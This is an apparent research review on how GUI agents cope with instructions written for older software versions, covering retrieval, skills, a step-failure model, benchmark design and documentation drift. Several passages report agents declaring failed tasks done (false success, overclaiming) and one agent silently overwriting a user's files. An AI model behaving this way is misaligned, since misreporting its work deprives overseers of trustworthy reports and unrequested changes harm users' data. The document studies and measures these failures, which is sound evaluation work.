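# How reliably GUI agents follow outdated instructions across software versions

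## How GUI agents use written instructions, and what an update changes

A GUI agent is an AI system that completes tasks by clicking, typing and scrolling in a graphical user interface (GUI). A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as filing an expense claim. The agent often also works from written instructions, such as a manual, a web tutorial or a procedure saved from an earlier job. Software changes with every release, but most text about it isn't updated. An instruction is outdated if it was correct for an earlier version but is wrong for the one the agent is using. Agents sometimes follow outdated instructions and fail, and sometimes notice the discrepancy and find another way. The outcome depends partly on how the instruction reached the agent and on what the update changed.

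The problem is older than today's agents. *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (Feng and Chen, 2026) describes earlier automation tools such as Selenium, which drives a web browser from a script. Those tools replayed fixed steps and located buttons by rigid selectors, so they coped badly with a changed layout. An agent built on a multimodal model, which takes in images as well as text, looks at the screen as it works, so a moved button need not stop it. This flexibility also makes its failures harder to predict, because a wrong step usually breaks a script, while an agent may correct the step or click something else.

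### The agent loop

A GUI agent works in a cycle. It observes the screen, chooses an action, finds where on the screen to perform it, carries it out and observes again. Grounding is the step of finding the element on the current screen that an instruction refers to.

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a report by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes an example task that takes only a few turns of this cycle. A small spreadsheet lists amounts for paper, ink and tape in May and June, with a total for May but not for June. The agent must enter the June total in cell C5 and save the file. It reads 130, 52 and 18 from a screenshot, adds them up and decides to enter 200 in C5. Grounding converts "C5" into the screen coordinates (210, 237). The agent clicks there, types 200, presses Enter and calls a tool that ends the task. A grading program then checks that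 C5 in the saved file shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed.

The brief includes a save step, but the agent never performs it because Excel for the web saves edits automatically and shows "Saved" beside the file name. A manual for an older desktop version of Excel might well end with "click the disk icon". An agent following that manual would have to work out that the last step is no longer needed.

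Some agents see only screenshots. Others also receive an accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on a screen that gives their roles, labels and positions (for example, a button labelled "Save" and its position). Operating systems and browsers produce these trees for screen readers and similar aids. Sager, Meyer and colleagues reviewed 87 agents in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* and found that the field is moving from text to images as the main form of observation. They favour images because textual views, such as a page's HTML code, differ so much in structure between applications. Sometimes agents have to use images. Office for the web, for example, draws much of its interface as a picture, so an agent cannot read the spreadsheet grid from the page's code.

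Written instructions can mislead the agent at two points in the cycle. They may prescribe the wrong action, such as a step that the new version no longer needs. Or they may prescribe the right action but describe the element wrongly, so the error starts at grounding. An agent that can run code avoids some of these problems, because a renamed menu doesn't affect a program that edits the file directly. When Artificial Analysis gave models code tools in place of the browser, the top models scored two to three points higher at a third to a half of the cost. However, many applications don't allow this kind of direct access, so the agent has to work through the interface.

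### Four routes from the page to the agent

Tutorials can reach an agent through training, when developers convert how-to pages into example runs and train the model on them. AgentTrek, for instance, extracts tasks from web tutorials and produces the runs by guided replay in real environments. Each example could carry two version labels, one for the version the tutorial describes and one for the version on which the replay ran, but both are easy to lose. A tutorial's date or version is often in a heading or footer, which a pipeline designed to extract steps may discard. Training then combines all the examples into one set of model weights, which don't separately record the source of each fact. The model has a chance to learn that a step is specific to one release only if the text of the example includes a version number.

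Retrieval supplies the document during the task without changing the model. The user may attach it, or a search component may pick passages from a collection. In one task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, the agent must file a reimbursement claim in a legacy portal by following a PDF tutorial. Retrieval can help where the model knows little about a program. In *TutorialGUI*, Fu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-5.5 search the official tutorials of six scientific applications, and its average success rate rose from 19.9% to 24.6%.

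Of the four routes, retrieval has the best chance of keeping the version label. Manuals commonly show it on the title page or in the web address, and a search system could copy it onto every passage and filter by it. The label is usually lost when the manual is split into passages. For example, the steps for exporting end up in a different passage from the title page, so a question about exporting retrieves the steps without the version.

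The third route runs through what the agent or its operator has stored. A skill is a reusable procedure, in text, code or both, that an agent loads for a type of task. Fu and colleagues, who build skills from manuals, define one as

$$s = \langle d, P, \Theta, A, Q \rangle$$

where $d$ is the goal, $P$ the preconditions, $\Theta$ the parameters, $A$ the procedure and $Q$ the expected effects. The definition has no element for the software version, although a line in $P$ such as "version 4 or later" would do. Before a skill enters their library, an agent runs it in the real application and a second model checks the effects, so each verified skill worked at least once on some version. Later rounds keep verified skills unchanged and do not run them again. That is harmless in an experiment on a fixed software configuration. On a computer that updates itself, the mark "verified" can outlive the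 version that earned it.

An agent's memory, the records of earlier runs that it can consult in later ones, also belongs to this route. A full log could start with the software's version number, and even a timestamp alone would let someone work out the version. But agents seldom have room to reread full logs, and a condensed note such as "export is under File" includes neither a version number nor a date.

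The last route is what the model retains from pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, which uses a broad collection of text. That text probably includes manuals, forum answers and blog posts about many releases of the same program, many of which don't give a version number near the relevant sentence. Naming the running version in the prompt may help the model recall the right instructions, but nobody can list what it has retained about a program or delete the outdated part. This retained material can affect any task, even when the operator supplies a current manual, so the agent may have to choose between two descriptions of the same menu.

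To check whether instructions match the software, an agent needs to know both the version they were written for and the version that is running. Even if the instructions still carry a version label, a screenshot of the main window rarely shows the running version. Finding it usually requires opening an "About" box, and many web applications don't show users a version number at all. If either version is missing, the agent can only infer a mismatch from a screen that looks different from what the instructions describe.

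### What an update can change

One of Feng and Chen's examples of a GUI agent's work is a weekday alarm for half past seven in the morning. On the alarm tab of a clock application, the agent looks for a repeating alarm, adds one if it finds none, and fills in the hour and the days. The task is small enough to show seven kinds of change side by side, here with invented updates to an imaginary clock application:

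- A label: the button "Add alarm" becomes "New".
- A position: the same button moves from the bottom of the screen to the top right corner.
- A menu path: alarms leave their own tab and move to Settings > Schedules.
- The order of steps: the application used to ask for the time and then the days, and now asks for the days first.
- A default value: a new alarm used to repeat every week, and now rings once unless the user switches repetition on.
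- The meaning of a value: day 1 used to be Sunday and is now Monday, so "select days 2 to 6" sets the alarm for Tuesday to Saturday.
- Whether a feature exists: the new version has no recurring alarms.

Some of these changes are easier for an agent to notice on the screen than others. If the "Add alarm" button is missing, an agent that looks at the screen can infer that "New" probably does the same job. A new menu path takes some searching, but the missing item prompts the agent to search. The changed default and the renumbered days give no such prompt. Every control in the instruction is still there and every step succeeds without an error, but the alarm is set incorrectly. If the feature has been removed, the agent can't do what the user asked within the application, and the useful response is to report that. One release can combine several of these changes, for example by moving a setting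 and changing its default.

A mismatch between the instructions and the screen is weak evidence of an update by itself. Feng and Chen point out that layouts also differ between devices and that elements move when an interface redraws. A tutorial with screenshots from a wide monitor can look wrong on a narrow one running the same version.

Instructions also fail for reasons other than being outdated. "Set the alarm for 7:30" is ambiguous on a twelve-hour clock in any version, because it could mean morning or evening. A procedure that leaves out the final tap on "Save" was incomplete from the day it was written. Fu and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to using tutorials, because the people who write them may omit intermediate actions or assume that the program is already in a certain state. An instruction can also be too new. "Tap the Weekdays shortcut" may be right for release 9 but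 useless to an office that still runs release 8. Version mismatch covers any difference between the version an instruction describes and the version that is running, whichever is newer. An instruction is outdated when the running version is the newer one.

A single failed run may not show whether the instruction was written for a different version or is itself defective, because in either case the agent may search for something that is not on the screen. Running the same instruction on the version it describes can distinguish the two. If it works there but fails on the running version, the mismatch caused the failure. If it fails on both, the text is defective, and a manual for the right version would also fail if it had the same gap.

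### What current agents can do

Success rates for computer-use agents go out of date quickly. Sager and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, but it covers papers up to 2024 and repeats a finding from that year that humans succeeded almost six times as often as agents. The finding came from OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition, the top score was 90.2% in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% there without an accessibility tree.

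The best GUI agents now rarely fail at basic actions such as clicking and typing. On Artificial Analysis's 52 office tasks, three models score 98% using only screenshots: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Five models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. In each of the seven models the firm audited, misreading the screen caused about half or more of the lost points. Models have also become better at locating elements on screen. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill in screenshots of professional software, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So when such an agent clicks the wrong thing while following a manual, an error in carrying out the click is no longer the first explanation to consider.

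Agents are less good at recognizing when they have failed. In the office tasks, 400 finished attempts lost points, and the models reported 349 of them as done without mentioning any limitation. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Poor planning and poor checking of results accounted for more of the genuine failures than execution and grounding errors did. The benchmarks' verdicts were wrong for 15.3% of the runs, about a third of those because the task itself was broken, which can happen when a task becomes outdated, as manuals do.

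Long tasks remain hard for agents. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 such tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the leaderboard's binary accuracy counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while its partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. In the June 2026 paper, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. Snorkel AI's current leaderboard, *OSWorld 2.0*, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3%, with a partial score of 77.7%. A second entry for the same model at the same effort setting is 31.4%, so the top figure needs some caution. Steel.dev, which tracks these results, warns that two releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, and that some companies report scores on a subset or on modified tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, another set of long professional workflows, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2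 Astra first with 47.5%.

An agent can also make missteps and still reach a good final result, so the result alone doesn't show how well it followed a procedure. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and scores agents on those. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, which scores only the end state.

The software in these tests mostly stays the same. XLANG Lab hosts the 31 websites of *OSWorld 2.0* itself, partly to avoid layout changes on live sites, and an agent sees the same interface on every run of a given release. An agent that scores well under those conditions could still do much worse after an update.

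## A model of the failure and the measures that follow from it

An agent's drop in performance after an update depends on how many steps of its instructions the update broke and what the agent does when it reaches a broken step. A small model of a single step is enough to work out how these two factors combine over a whole task and what a test must hold fixed to measure the drop.

### The four parts of a step

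An instruction is a list of steps. Each step has an intent (what the step is for), a target (the element to act on), an action (what to do with that element) and an expected result (what should be true afterwards). Many manuals give only the target and the action ("click File > Export") and leave the reader to infer the intent and the expected result.

Here is one such step from an invented accounting program, with an update that changes everything except the intent:

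| Part | In the manual | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Put the table in a file that another program can read | Unchanged |
| Target | "Export" in the File menu | The item is in the Share menu |
| Action | Click it once | A click opens a list of formats, and the user must pick one |
| Expected result | A file with commas between the values | A file with semicolons between the values |

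An agent that knows the intent can try to repair the step by looking for another way to get a readable file. The intent becomes unachievable only if the developer removes exporting altogether, and even then the user still wants the file.

An expected result can also go out of date while the step still works. If the old version showed "Export complete" and the new one shows nothing, an agent that waits for the message may repeat or abandon a step that succeeded.

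Some recent formats for stored procedures already separate these parts. *Work2Skill* (2026), a method for turning recordings of people's work into skills, requires targets described by meaning instead of screen coordinates, and a visible check after each critical change. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) splits a workflow into a part tied to one application, such as its screens and visible cues, and a transferable part that may not contain the application's labels. *SKILL.nb* (2026) keeps the instructions, the code, the gates (automatic checks that a step must pass) and the observed outputs in one notebook. The skill definition from Fu and colleagues also includes expected effects, but only for the procedure as a whole, whereas a check on every step shows which step broke.

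### From one step to a whole task

Suppose that a step of an older instruction still holds on the running version with probability $q$. If it does not hold, the agent notices with probability $d$. Having noticed, it recovers with probability $r$, meaning that it achieves the step's intent in some other way. The step then succeeds with probability

$$s = q + (1-q)\,d\,r$$

and if the steps are independent, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $s^n$.

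If each step of a ten-step instruction has a 95% chance of still holding, an agent that never recovers completes the task with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. If the agent notices 80% of the broken steps and recovers from 70% of those, the per-step success probability $s$ rises to $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.978$, and the agent completes the task with probability 0.80. If it notices only 20% of the broken steps, that probability falls to 0.64.

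Noticing and recovering appear in the formula only as a product, so noticing more failures doesn't help an agent that can't recover from them. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found this pattern in agents that call software tools. Warning the agents about a silent failure left performance at the baseline, and performance improved only when the warning came with a list of recovery tools.

The formula flatters suspicious agents, because it assumes that they leave valid steps alone. Let $a$ be the probability that an agent wrongly abandons a valid step and so fails it. Then

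$$s = q(1-a) + (1-q)\,d\,r$$

With the numbers above, $a = 0.03$ is enough to bring task success back down to 0.60. Valid steps outnumber broken ones by nineteen to one, so spoiling one valid step in 33 cancels the gain from all the recoveries. A remedy that makes agents rely less on their instructions therefore also needs to be tested on current instructions.

The formula also leaves out the mistakes an agent makes even with a perfect manual. If the agent completes 90% of the tasks with current instructions, and those mistakes are independent of the outdated steps, its success rate with the outdated manual would be roughly $0.9 \times 0.80 = 0.72$.

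### Where the steps depend on each other

The weakest assumption is that steps break independently, because one renamed menu breaks every step that passes through it. Suppose the ten steps use five menus, two steps per menu, and each menu independently has a 95% chance of being unchanged. Each step holds with probability 0.95, but the whole instruction holds with probability $0.95^5 = 0.77$ instead of 0.60. If all ten steps used the same menu, the figure would be 0.95. The average number of broken steps is the same in every case, but when steps share menus, the broken steps are concentrated in fewer tasks.

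One recovery can also help with several steps, because an agent that has found the renamed menu once need not search for it again. But an agent that misses an error builds later steps on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats $p^N$, the chance of $N$ correct steps in a row, only as a baseline and collects evidence that errors lead to more errors. In one older coding agent, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit, though harder tasks may account for part of that gap. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a similar decline within long runs, with mean step accuracy falling from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

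To allow for this, Wang and colleagues use three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If they recover with probability 0.25 per step, about 60% do. These are computed examples, not measurements. Their model suits outdated instructions better than $s^n$ in one respect, because it allows for an agent discovering at step nine that step two went wrong.

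Plotting success against task length does not give a reliable estimate of $s$. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a roughly constant rate per minute of human working time, so that doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The step model behaves the same way, so a success rate of 0.80 at ten steps becomes 0.64 at twenty. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve can't support that conclusion, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have $s = 0.99$ and half have $s = 0.90$. Average success is 0.63 at ten steps and 0.47 at twenty. Squaring the unrounded ten-step average gives only 0.39, so the failure rate seems to fall, though it is constant in every task.

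The same caution applies to an older result from the automation company UiPath. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 67–85% on simple interactions and 9–19% on complex workflows, and attributed the drop to fundamental limits in how agents handle memory and planning. That may be right, but ten interactions in a row with an 85% chance of success each, or six with a 67% chance, would give an overall success rate in the same range.

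Zhao proposes repeating runs and observing the same task at two lengths. In four experiments with two AI models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which both lengths shared. So a value of $s$ from short procedures may be too optimistic for long ones.

### Why silent failures are harder to notice

A missing button raises $d$ because the agent can't perform the next action. A changed separator in an exported file lowers $d$, as the changed default does in the alarm example, because the only sign of the change is inside a file that the agent has no reason to open.

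Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured the difference in agents that call tools. Apart from the control runs, each test run contained one fault, which either produced an explicit error or returned a wrong value of the right type and shape. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with explicit errors and 58.8% of those with wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs without a fault, so they would have made some of these detections anyway. If false reports are equally likely in all runs, $d$ was about 0.88 for explicit errors and 0.44 for wrong values. With $q$ and $r$ as before, the ten-step task would succeed with probability 0.82 for explicit errors and 0.70 for wrong values.

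The AI models in that experiment, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, were smaller or older than today's best, and they read tool replies rather than screens. Browser tests support the same conclusion. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 519 tasks on unmodified websites and again with one controlled change to each task. In one group of changes, the server reported success but stored nothing. Six agents failed 70% of those runs. They also failed about 44% of all tasks on the unmodified sites, so the false success reports do not explain every failure in the group.

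Agents may also fail to act on evidence that is in view. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the final failure. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The median error started 18% of the way through the run. Late discovery lowers $r$ as well as $d$. If the agent has already emailed the badly formatted file to a customer, exporting it again does not undo the email.

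Noticing a fault, changing the plan and recovering need to be recorded separately, because one can rise while another falls. In Kraishan's experiment, models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, changed their plan 10.4 points more often, and recovered at about the same rate.

### Three arms on the same tasks

Estimating $q$, $d$ and $r$ takes a record of every step. The total damage is easier to measure. Choose a set of tasks and one version of the software, and run every task under three conditions, or arms: with no instructions, with instructions for the running version, and with instructions for an earlier version. The AI model, the request, the step limit and access to web search stay the same. If $S$ is the success rate in each arm, three differences follow:

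$$\text{benefit of current instructions} = S_{\text{current}} - S_{\text{none}}$$

$$\text{staleness cost} = S_{\text{current}} - S_{\text{outdated}}$$

$$\text{net harm} = S_{\text{none}} - S_{\text{outdated}}$$

The staleness cost is the sum of the other two. Here are invented results for two programs, one that the AI model knows fairly well from its training and one that it hardly knows:

| | Familiar program | Unfamiliar program |
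|---|---|---|
| Success with no instructions | 50% | 30% |
| Success with current instructions | 70% | 70% |
| Success with outdated instructions | 40% | 40% |
| Benefit of current instructions | 20 points | 40 points |
| Staleness cost | 30 points | 30 points |
| Net harm | 10 points | −10 points |

Replacing the outdated manual adds 30 points in both cases. Until it is replaced, the agent does better without it on the familiar program but better with it on the unfamiliar one. An experiment without the first arm would not show this difference.

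Outdated and current instructions have to be tested on the same software version, because an update can itself make a task harder or easier. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks in the version its manual describes, and on 40% with the same manual after an update. Some of that 30-point drop might remain even with a perfect new manual, because the new interface could be harder to use. The two sets of instructions should also match in length and style and differ only where the software changed, so that the comparison doesn't include differences in how well they are written.

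An agent given no instructions still has what its AI model retained from training, so net harm compares the outdated manual with that knowledge. Net harm can therefore differ between AI models even if the manual and the software stay the same.

Most studies of skills have only some of these arms. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) gives the agent the same request with no skill, with a skill that a person chose for the task, and with a library from which the agent must choose. This separates the value of a skill's content from the difficulty of finding it, but no arm uses an outdated skill. According to *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), most work on skills uses one fixed snapshot of the software. The browser experiment from Yin and colleagues changes the website but supplies no written procedure, so it measures the effect of a changed environment, not of outdated text. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues,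 2026) runs all three arms, but with tools that change silently and with the agent's own earlier experience in place of a manual.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures environment robustness as a ratio, accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. A fall from 70% to 40% and a fall from 35% to 20% both give 0.57, though the first means twice as many additional failed tasks. The cap would also hide any improvement under the altered conditions. Differences in percentage points avoid both problems, and readers can still calculate the ratio if a study reports the success rate of each arm.

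### What success rates leave out

Two agents with the same staleness cost can do very different amounts of damage, because one may stop and report that the menu is missing while the other sets the wrong option and reports that the job is done.

The second case is a false success, a failed task that the agent reports as done. Its rate can be measured as a share of failures or of runs reported as done, so the denominator needs to be stated. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, succeeds in 40, fails in 60 and reports 45 of the failures as done. The false-success rate is 75% of failures. If the agent also reports its 40 successes as done, 53% of its "done" reports are wrong. Yin and colleagues give both kinds of figure for their changed websites. In 75% of the six agents' failures, the agent had declared the run finished with a required change missing. Depending on the agent, 54–85% of the runs declared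 finished had failed.

The rate of false success also depends on whether anyone besides the agent can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. False success made up 44–52% of failures when only the agent could act on the system, and 3% when a simulated user could check the system's state.

An agent can produce a false success without contradicting anything it has seen. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) defines an overclaim more narrowly, as a claim that conflicts with the agent's own tool records. An agent that exports a file with the wrong separator and never opens it has produced a false success but perhaps no overclaim. Training the agent to report its records honestly would not prevent that failure, but having it read back the stored result might. It therefore helps to record the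 read-back rate, the share of runs in which the agent checks what the software stored. The lookup rate, the share of runs in which the agent consults current documentation before acting, measures how often it looked for a mismatch.

Extra steps are how many more steps an agent takes on a task with outdated instructions than with current ones. They measure the additional work of recoveries, which the success rate doesn't reflect. An agent that gives up early also takes few steps, so the comparison makes most sense on tasks the agent completes with both sets of instructions. Those tend to be the easier tasks, so the total for all runs should also be reported.

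Harmful side effects are changes that the task did not call for. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes an agent that tidies a folder as asked but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. To catch such cases, Yin and colleagues grade each run against two lists, the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent that also marks a sixth, unrelated message fails. Evaluators should count side effects in both successful and failed runs, and report them separately from any average. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall score because an average can hide rare, catastrophic harm. Rare harm is also easy to miss in testing. If none appears in 180 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%.

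Finally, reporting each pair of versions separately shows whether the damage comes from steady drift or from one redesign. An average can hide this difference. Losses of 2, 5 and 38 points from outdated instructions across three updates average 15 points, which does not describe any of the updates well.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose each arm has 180 tasks, with success near 50% without instructions and 40% with outdated ones. If the arms use different tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

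$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{180} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{180}} \approx 0.102$$

or about 10 points. The measured net harm would be 10 points, give or take 10. If the true harm were 10 points, a test of this size would detect it only about half the time. By the usual formula for sample size, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts to AI evaluations, an 80% chance of detection takes about 385 tasks per arm. With only the 108 tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, the margin would be about 13 points.

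Running the same tasks in both arms helps a good deal, because much of the noise comes from some tasks being harder than others. Miller writes the gain as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{paired}) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{unpaired}) - \frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are a task's expected scores in the two arms and $n$ is the number of tasks. The more the arms agree on which tasks are hard, the smaller the margin.

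In the example, suppose 63 of the 180 tasks succeed in both arms, 81 in neither, 27 only without instructions, and 9 only with the outdated ones. The success rates are still 50% and 40%, but the margin of error on their difference shrinks from 10.2 points to 6.4. McNemar's test uses only the 36 tasks whose outcomes differ between the arms. Its statistic is $(27-9)^2/36 = 9$, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the same success rates came from two separate sets of tasks, the difference would narrowly miss significance.

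Some of those 36 tasks would have changed result anyway, because agents don't behave identically from run to run. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GUI agents twice on the same 278 tasks. Overall pass rates differed by at most 1.4 points, but agents using a browser tool got the same result both times on only 91.0–97.5% of tasks. At 91%, about 16 of 180 tasks would change result even if the instructions stayed the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that coding agents' total scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs, including at the setting meant to remove randomness. A 3-point drop measured with one run per task is therefore weak evidence that outdated instructions hurt performance.

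Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Combining repetition with pairing makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for a coding benchmark with 164 questions and success near 50%. The smallest significant difference between two AI models is about 11 percentage points with an unpaired comparison, 8 with a paired one, and 2–4 with a paired comparison of averaged runs.

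Repeated runs also support a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that $k$ runs of the same task all succeed. An office that runs the same procedure every Monday may care about this more than about average success. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, combine pass^k with two paired tests. They apply McNemar's test to whether each task succeeds in every run, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successes per task. The Wilcoxon test can detect a fall from three successes to two or from two to one, but McNemar's test would miss the latter.

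All of these margins assume that tasks are independent, and the renamed menu again breaks that assumption. If 180 tasks are split evenly across 12 applications, one redesign can make all 15 tasks in an application fail together. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between the paired differences within an application, the 6.4-point margin grows to about 10 points. Miller recommends standard errors that account for such clusters, and found them up to three times as large on real benchmarks as those that assume independence. For a claim about updates in general, each update is a cluster, so 180 tasks on one new release provide a sample of only one update.

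## How quickly software and its instructions drift apart

The examples in the step model set $q$, the probability that a step of an older instruction still holds, at 95%. For real software, $q$ depends on how often developers change the interface and how soon anyone corrects the instructions. Release schedules, old documentation, broken test scripts and benchmark repair logs provide evidence about this. These are field records that people kept in the course of other work, without controlling what changed between dates.

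### How often developers release updates

Developers update 75% of the 1,000 Google Play apps with the most ratings at least monthly and 96% at least yearly, according to 42matters' *App Update Frequency Statistics 2026*. The share updated weekly varies more between 42matters' snapshots, at 28% in this one and 40% in another. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) announced that Google's Chrome had moved from a release every four weeks to one every two weeks. At the new pace, a guide to Chrome's settings falls 26 releases behind in a year instead of 13.

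But an update may fix a security hole and leave every menu alone. Suppose that each release breaks a given step with probability $b$, independently of the releases before it. After $k$ releases,

$$q = (1-b)^k$$

With 26 releases a year and $b = 0.2\%$, $q$ is 0.95 after a year. If the developers ship the same changes in 13 larger releases, $b$ is about 0.4% and $q$ is again 0.95. So a faster schedule doesn't by itself make instructions expire sooner, but it does make version numbers less useful for spotting outdated ones. With a release every two weeks, almost every manual describes a different version from the running one, even if all its steps still work. An agent that rejected any manual with the wrong version number would reject almost all of them.

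### Documentation that outlives the software

Documentation for programmers gives a better idea of how long errors last. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) searched the introductory pages and wikis of more than 3,000 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for the names of functions, variables and other parts of the code. They counted a name as outdated if the code contained it when someone last edited the page but no longer does. In one Google project, for example, developers renamed a setting in June 2018 but left the old name in the installation guide.

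Among the most popular projects, 28.9% contained at least one outdated name at the time of the scan, and 82.3% of those with a full history analysis had contained one at some point. Google's projects had lower rates, 5.4% and 29.7%, perhaps because they are smaller.

The share of individual names that were outdated was much lower, at 3.9% in the popular projects. Those projects' documents averaged about 21 names each. If names went stale independently, about 56% of documents that long would contain an outdated one. The actual share was 19%, and the affected documents had about four outdated names each. Differences in document length explain some of the gap, but it could also arise if a single change often breaks several references on the same page, like the renamed menu in the step model.

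The outdated names still in the documentation had been wrong for 4.7 years on average. Of the names that projects eventually fixed, however, about 45% were fixed within a month. Because errors that are fixed quickly don't stay in the documentation, most of the errors an agent finds there will be old.

Even the quick repairs were often changes to the code rather than to the document. Maintainers edited or deleted the document for 39% of the 23,588 outdated names in the popular projects' histories. For another 35%, the name came back into the code, often because developers had deleted many files and then restored them.

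The method can only detect names that disappear. If a function keeps its name but starts to do something different, the method doesn't flag the page. A similar change in a GUI would be a new default setting that leaves every button in an instruction where it was. Some detections are also false alarms. Tan and colleagues reported outdated names to 15 actively maintained Google projects. Four responded positively, four said that the documentation was fine, and seven had not replied. The 3.9% error rate is also for names in code, so it is weak evidence of the rate for menu labels.

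Instructions can already be obsolete when they are posted, and a search system that prefers recent pages would not filter these out. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 52,177 answers from the programming forum that had a comment containing a word such as "deprecated" or "outdated". In 58.4% of cases, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, which suggests that the answer was obsolete when it was posted. Only 20.5% of obsolete answers were ever updated.

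These figures cover only answers that somebody noticed were obsolete. A new answer probably gets more scrutiny than an old one, so the sample may miss many answers that went stale years later without a comment. The researchers' own check also found the keyword search only 75% accurate. Corrections often appeared in comments below the answer, so an agent given only the answer would miss them.

Deleting all obsolete answers would also be wrong, because people who still run older versions of the software may need them. For example, one comment in the study describes an answer as obsolete from version 3.0.0 of Rails, a framework for building websites, but it may still help someone running an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues recommend that writers state the version for which their answer is valid.

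### What test scripts showed before agents existed

Software testers faced the same problem long before GUI agents did. For each step, a recorded test stores an action and a locator, an expression that identifies one element on the page. After an update, the locator may match nothing or match the wrong element. The most fragile kind is an absolute path, such as "the third link in the second table". If a developer adds a table at the top of the page, that path no longer identifies the same link, even though the link has not changed.

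WATER, a research tool from 2011, compared a test's behavior on the old and new versions of a web application and suggested repairs for such breaks, such as a new locator for the same element. ROBULA+, an algorithm from 2016, was designed to prevent them. It starts with an expression that matches every element on the page and adds details until only the target matches, preferring details that seldom change. In its developers' tests, this reduced the fragility of locators by 90% compared with absolute paths and by 63% compared with locators produced by the recording tool Selenium IDE. The same update can therefore break most scripts of one kind and few of another, so an application has no single breakage rate.

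Developers of agent benchmarks have arrived at similar rules, because automatic graders also have to recognize elements. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for phone agents, identifies an element mainly by its visible text. It uses internal identifiers to narrow the match and avoids coordinates because the element may not be in the same place on every visit.

Written instructions also use locators, in effect. "Click Export" depends on a label, so it still works if the button moves, while "click the third icon" depends on a position and still works if the developer renames the icon.

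A script's breakage rate is a poor estimate of an agent's failure rate. It may be too high, because an agent can sometimes recover from a broken step and a script can't. It may also be too low, because a script can run without error through a form whose default value has changed, and the test will pass unless the tester added a check of the stored value.

### Benchmarks on software that keeps changing

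OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks, needed extensive repairs within 15 months of its release in April 2024. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how roughly ten people worked for about two months on more than 300 reported problems. The team had spent over 400 hours on checks before the first release.

Some of the problems came from changes to real websites and applications. Speedtest.net removed the option to export results as a CSV file, which one task required. Chrome's settings pages moved to new addresses, airlines changed their search forms, and the car rental site Budget.com added a CAPTCHA. An agent following an old tutorial could have run into the same changes.

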